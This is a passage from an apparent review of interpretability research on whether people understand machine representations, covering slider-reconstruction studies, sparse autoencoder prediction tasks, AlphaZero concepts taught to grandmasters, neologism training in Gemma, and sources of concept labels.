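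In their own study of 58 people, Elisha and colleagues add the useful condition that different people's descriptions of a concept should resemble each other but not the descriptions of other concepts. Otherwise, a set of concepts that everyone described as "animal" would get a perfect score. Even with this condition, measuring agreement among participants favours concepts that most people share. A variable that only a pathologist could name would score badly with a general audience, although it might be exactly what the pathologist needs.

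### Reconstructing pictures with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement scores with what people understand. In their task, a participant sees two pictures made by the same decoder and has a slider for each variable. The participant moves the sliders until one picture matches the other closely enough, and can skip a question after 30 seconds. This is name transfer in reverse, since the person adjusts the machine's variables and sees which property of the picture changes.

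The first tests used two artificial data sets with five factors each. One contained simple shapes. The other contained curves that add a wave to a straight line:

xₜ = G₁t + G₂ + G₃ sin(G₄t + G₅).

For each data set, Ross and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder whose sliders controlled the true factors. Fifteen online workers per data set answered five questions about each of the three models and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

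| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People completed more questions with the models that had higher disentanglement scores. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was highly significant, while the differences involving the VAE were only marginally significant. This is good evidence that disentanglement helps people, but the scores don't fully predict how easy people find a model. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, yet people found the one for curves about as easy as the true factors and the one for shapes nearly as hard as the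 autoencoder.

Comments from a small pilot study suggest a reason. In the VAE for curves, one slider controlled the slope and another the height. In the VAE for shapes, two sliders moved the object diagonally, and the participant found them confusing and had to experiment. This diagonal movement resembles the 45-degree rotation, yet Marconato and colleagues give rotated coordinates as an example of a map that people can follow. The comments came from one person, and the sliders also moved the shape unevenly, but there is little other evidence about which block-wise maps people can simulate.

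Even with the true factors, participants failed to complete a quarter of the questions about shapes. Perfect disentanglement therefore doesn't guarantee that people can quickly control a representation, at least when the sliders are unlabeled.

Used alone, a simpler task might have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the autoencoder was easier to understand than the true factors. Ross and colleagues hid the value of one variable and asked people to judge from example pictures whether it was low, medium or high. For curves, participants were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant. The true factors also included angles, and an angle near 0° looks almost the same as one near 360°.

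The last test used handwritten digits, which have no known true factors. Each of 105 workers used one model and answered seven questions. With five variables, the completion rates were 38% for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 51% for InfoGAN (another kind of image generator), 62% for the β-TCVAE and 73% for a β-TCVAE trained with digit labels. The labels gave the last model a control for choosing the digit directly, and all ten students in accompanying interviews mentioned this control.

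The gap between the best and worst models may be larger than reported, because the analysis left out workers who completed none of the seven questions. For models with ten variables, it kept 88% of the workers who used the model with digit labels but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder.

The students also tried to name the variables. Four called the control for the digit "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". On average, only 20% could name any variable of the autoencoder. One student understood what some β-TCVAE sliders did but knew no agreed word for it, a problem the instructions in *FaCT* mention. When students didn't understand a model, they moved the sliders one by one and watched the match percentage. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Completing the task is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than naming the variables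 consistently.

### Newer tests of prediction and control

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants looked at five images that strongly activated one variable of a sparse autoencoder and described what the variable responded to. They then saw ten other images, five of them random, and predicted whether the activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 parts of each image. The prediction task has an advantage over description alone, because a vague description such as "nature" would not help much with it.

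The experiment covered only two variables, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, because even these took participants 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need nearly 6,900 hours to go through Steerling-8B's roughly 33,000 labelled concepts.

*LatentGandr* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well people can control an image generator, similar to the slider task. Participants recreated a target image with one of two tools. One had sliders for the main directions in which all the generator's images vary. In the other, people first picked a neighbourhood of similar images and then adjusted directions calculated for that neighbourhood. The researchers measured the number of actions, the time and the remaining distance from the target. But the tools differed in their variables and their interface, so either could explain a better result with one tool. Ross and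 colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model while keeping the interface nearly the same.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

These tests mostly reward representations that fit what people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that a machine has and people lack. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human.

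They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, and search for the sparsest direction that fits a set of example positions or sequences of moves. They keep a concept only if another AI system can learn it from examples and use it. It must also be novel, which they measure by rebuilding v from two sets of directions, one taken from AlphaZero's games and one from human games:

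novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

A concept passes if this is positive no matter how many directions they use. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that AI systems could learn.

Four grandmasters, all winners of world titles, then took part in a study. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

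| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward. This provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, which weakened the king's defences, and AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the same square. In one continuation, that small weakness allows a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept, but found two of four in the new puzzles.

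Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players might also have picked up AlphaZero's general style of play rather than the particular concepts. For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned. The study is decent evidence that experts can learn from the program, but weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the vectors represent.

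It's also unclear how different these concepts were from human ones. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles, and the grandmasters discussed them in ordinary chess terms. The grandmasters may have learned new rules about when to use concepts they already had.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to get around the lack of a shared language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for creating one. They expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on closer inspection. Suppose one activation in a network tracks whether a review is positive. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it behaves like their own concept, while a new name such as "sentiment-M" reminds them that it may not. People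 can also combine a new word with ordinary ones, for example asking for answers that are "good-M but short".

One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but say it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in the paper's title. Another objection is that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues think the gap is more likely to grow, because a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do.

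Their experiments add a word to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma and train only the numbers that represent this word. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. A new word trained to mean "varied" raised the chance considerably. Another word captured answer quality as Gemma rates it. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. These results show that new words can control a model, but the experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that people can learn a machine's concepts this way.

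Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to explain their new words. One model described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked explanations by putting them into prompts and testing whether they produced the intended behaviour. But some explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in a similar way. An explanation can therefore pass this test without helping a human reader.

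### When the vocabulary grows

Defenders of concept alignment can reply that a concept becomes part of a person's vocabulary once they have learned it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes concepts that people already understand from those they could understand given the right explanation. It describes an optimistic principle that people could come to understand machine concepts in this second way, given enough time and memory. On this view, the patient's trouble with "intraepithelial" is temporary, because a doctor can explain in a minute that it means "within the layer of cells that lines a surface".

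This reply seems right, but it causes problems, some of them mild, for a definition that takes the vocabulary H as fixed. An unchanged network can be misaligned on Monday and aligned on Friday, so alignment has to be defined for a particular person at a particular time. Learning can also break alignment, because the definition requires a variable for every concept. If someone learns to judge how rough a metal ball is, and the machine has no variable for roughness, the representation stops being aligned, even though the person understands it as well as before. Marconato and colleagues allow for concepts that no explanation mentions, which would fix this.

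The more serious problem is that if people can add any concept they like to H, almost any variable can meet the monotonicity condition and count as aligned. For example, the scrambled temperature variable stores levels 1 to 5 as 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. A determined user could learn a new concept, "zeb", which is highest at level 2 and then falls through levels 4, 1, 5 and 3. The variable increases steadily with zeb, so the two are perfectly aligned.

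To avoid this, the definition would need a limit on the amount of teaching and a test on new cases. The chess study had both, since each grandmaster saw only four examples per concept and then had to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This range differs between people, and Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because they were more likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas. Such a definition would replace the concepts a person has with those they could learn from a reasonable amount of teaching, which are even harder to measure.

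### Who supplies the labels

Labels from the user are expensive, so developers look for substitutes, and Marconato and colleagues consider several. Crowd workers can label everyday properties such as colour, but not the signs of a disease. Online collections and language models are cheaper, but they may lack a concept the user needs or mix several people's meanings under one name. None of these sources can guarantee alignment with a particular person's concepts.

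Language models seem able to replace typical annotators in some routine checks. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when 30 variables of a language model's sparse autoencoders would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. The match rate may be misleadingly high, because two judges will agree on most predictions if both almost always answer "inactive".

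In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated automatic interpretations of 40 such variables without seeing the system's scores. They agreed on the interpretation's plausibility for 92.5% of the variables, and the system's score matched each person's verdict for more than 92%. But two annotators are too few to reveal the kind of variation that Marti and colleagues found with about 90 people per word. A plausible interpretation can also be wrong. Joshi and colleagues note in *Position* that automatic interpretations can score highly even on random structure.

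Marconato and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers train a network on general labels first and then adjust it with a few labels from the user. This should work well when people differ only in where they draw a concept's boundary. If a network distinguishes 100 shades between orange and red, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find where a user thinks red begins, because each answer halves the remaining range. It would work less well for a concept like "graceful", where people may be judging by different properties. If the general labels don't cover those properties, the network has to learn them from the user's examples.

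They also suggest asking the user only about the least aligned concepts. But developers would first have to identify these concepts, and Marconato and colleagues say that estimating alignment without a full set of labels is an open problem. Asking users which labels look wrong would probably miss many errors, because people readily assume that others mean the same thing by a word.
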